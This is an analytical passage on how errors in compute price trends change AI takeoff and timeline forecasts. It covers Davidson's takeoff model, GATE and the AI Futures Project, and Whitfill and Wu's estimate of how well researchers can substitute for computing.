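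The assumption about spending was less accurate than the one about chip prices. It had spending double every two years, which is growth of 41% a year, but the cost of frontier training runs has grown 3.5-fold a year since 2020. A perfect forecast of chip prices would have corrected only a small part of the error in projected training compute.

In Davidson's 2023 takeoff model, research determines the price of computing. As companies spend more on hardware research, a dollar buys more operations, and AI systems that can do some of this research speed it up. Past prices affect the forecast because they are used to estimate the return to research. According to *GATE*, Davidson used GPU data from 2006 to 2022 and estimated that hardware efficiency doubled about 5.2 times for each doubling of research effort, with a range of 4.3 to 7.1.

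An error in the price trend would change that estimate proportionally. If a price series improved 49% a year instead of 33%, the estimated return would rise from 5.2 to about 7.4, just above Davidson's range. The model would then predict faster hardware progress from the same research spending.

Users can test changes like this in Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, which presents Davidson's model with 10,000 random combinations of its settings. The site also ranks the settings by importance, though Epoch AI describes that analysis as superficial.

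The model originally predicted AGI, roughly AI that can do almost any cognitive work, in 2040. With newer data, the AI Futures Project reports medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Effective compute grew about 2.5-fold a year in the original settings and about 12-fold in later estimates. Raising growth in operations per dollar from 33% to 49% would account for about 7% of that change on a logarithmic scale. Most of the change came from faster growth in spending and faster algorithmic progress.

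GATE works in a similar way but starts from a recent chip price. Its initial $10^{18}$ operations per year per dollar roughly matches an H100 priced at $30,000 to $40,000. Hardware efficiency grows 27.5% a year at first. Doubling research spending raises the growth rate by about 10%, while a tenfold improvement in the hardware lowers it by 16%, because further gains get harder to find.

Software efficiency in GATE initially grows 70% a year, so hardware provides less than a third of the fall in the price of effective compute. If hardware efficiency grew 49% a year instead of 27.5%, a fixed budget would buy GATE's four-year gain in effective compute about eight months sooner. The effect would probably be smaller in the full model, because the budget grows and better hardware helps only newly bought chips, while better software also helps old ones. AGI arrives in 2034 under GATE's median settings,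 according to the AI Futures Project.

The AI Futures Project's model has no separate price of computing. Its forecasters project the quantity of computing at the leading AI company and combine it with research labour and algorithmic progress. The *Compute Forecast* for the group's earlier AI 2027 scenario projected that global AI computing would grow 2.25-fold a year and the leading company's share 1.5-fold, so that company's computing would grow about 3.4-fold a year.

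Such a projection still implies a price trend, because the chips have to be bought. If operations per dollar grew 36% a year instead of 49%, and spending each year were unchanged from the projection, annual growth in computing would fall from 3.4-fold to 3.1-fold. The leader would then take about two years and two months to reach the amount of computing projected for two years.

The closest published test is the change from the AI 2027 model to the AI Futures Project's December 2025 version. Slower projected growth in computing and labour made the median date for a superhuman coder about a year later, and including the computing used for experiments added about another year. The first figure combines computing with labour, so it doesn't isolate the effect of computing or of its price.

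In the August 2026 version, the AI Futures Project added estimates based on how much AI speeds up programmers and on AI companies' revenue. Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, called the projections of computing and labour "somewhat rough" and said they had not changed since December, although Halstead now expected more spending on AI infrastructure. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) had expected growth in training compute to slow, which would delay progress.

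The latest forecasts by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, depend much more on how far AI is already speeding up AI research than on the choice of measure. They cite METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. They now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Over one year, a fixed budget buys only about 10% more computing if operations per dollar grow by 49% rather than 36%.

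### Can researchers replace computing?

AI that does research would provide far more labour without immediately providing more chips. Whether this leads to very fast progress depends partly on how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) try to estimate how well it can from AI labs' past choices, using a price of computing.

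The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures how easily computing and researchers can replace each other. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to computing, a lab that minimizes its costs raises its computing per researcher by $\sigma$%. The two are good substitutes if $\sigma$ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. When they are complements, a shortage of computing eventually limits what any number of researchers can achieve.

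In Whitfill and Wu's model, explosive progress from software alone is plausible if $\sigma$ is above 1. If $\sigma$ is below 1, ideas would have to get easier to find so quickly that even a fixed number of human researchers could produce an explosion, which they consider fairly implausible.

They used 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and estimated

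$$\ln\frac{K}{H} = \text{constant} + \sigma \ln\frac{w}{r}$$

where $K$ is research computing, $H$ is the number of employees, $w$ is the wage and $r$ is the price of computing. (Here $H$ no longer means hardware efficiency.) For $r$, they divided GPU rental prices by peak operations, matching each lab to a cloud provider and to the chips it probably used that year. They allowed for constant differences between labs.

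The main estimate was 2.58, which suggests that researchers can replace computing fairly easily. A second version, which assumed that experiments have to grow with the largest models, gave −0.10. That is statistically indistinguishable from zero and would mean that extra researchers are useless without more large experiments.

The second result is less informative than it looks because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research computing. They assumed that it was always a third of training compute. As they acknowledge, this fixes the number of experiments a lab could run at the scale of its largest models, so their data can't show how labs changed that number when prices changed.

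Different errors in the price of computing affect the main estimate differently. If every rental price were 40% too high, the constant would change but $\sigma$ would not. Random errors, such as assigning a lab the wrong chip in some years, would usually move the estimate towards zero.

An error in the trend is more serious. Suppose computing per employee grows 2.5-fold a year and wages rise 10%. If operations per dollar grow 49% a year, the regression gives an elasticity of about 1.9. If the forecaster's price series shows only 36% growth, the estimate rises to 2.3, even though the lab's choices are the same. A series with 21% growth gives 3.2. Understating how quickly computing became cheaper makes researchers look like better substitutes for it than they are.

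Whitfill and Wu's estimate of $\sigma$ depends heavily on the price series. When they changed only how they calculated compute prices in a robustness check, $\sigma$ fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but the two estimates fall on opposite sides of 1, the dividing line in their model. The lower estimate has a standard error of 0.10, so the data can't clearly distinguish it from 1.

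Moving $\sigma$ from just above 1 to just below it changes the theoretical long-run outcome more than it changes the next few years. If computing and labour start with equal weight and $\sigma$ is 0.89, adding unlimited researchers could still raise total research effort more than 300-fold before the fixed supply of computing prevented further increases. With a $\sigma$ of 0.5, it could only double research effort. An elasticity slightly below 1 therefore rules out unlimited growth from labour alone but still leaves room for a large acceleration.

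Newer work hasn't settled whether computing is a bottleneck. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* treats computing for experiments as a possible bottleneck, and *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes the evidence as mixed.
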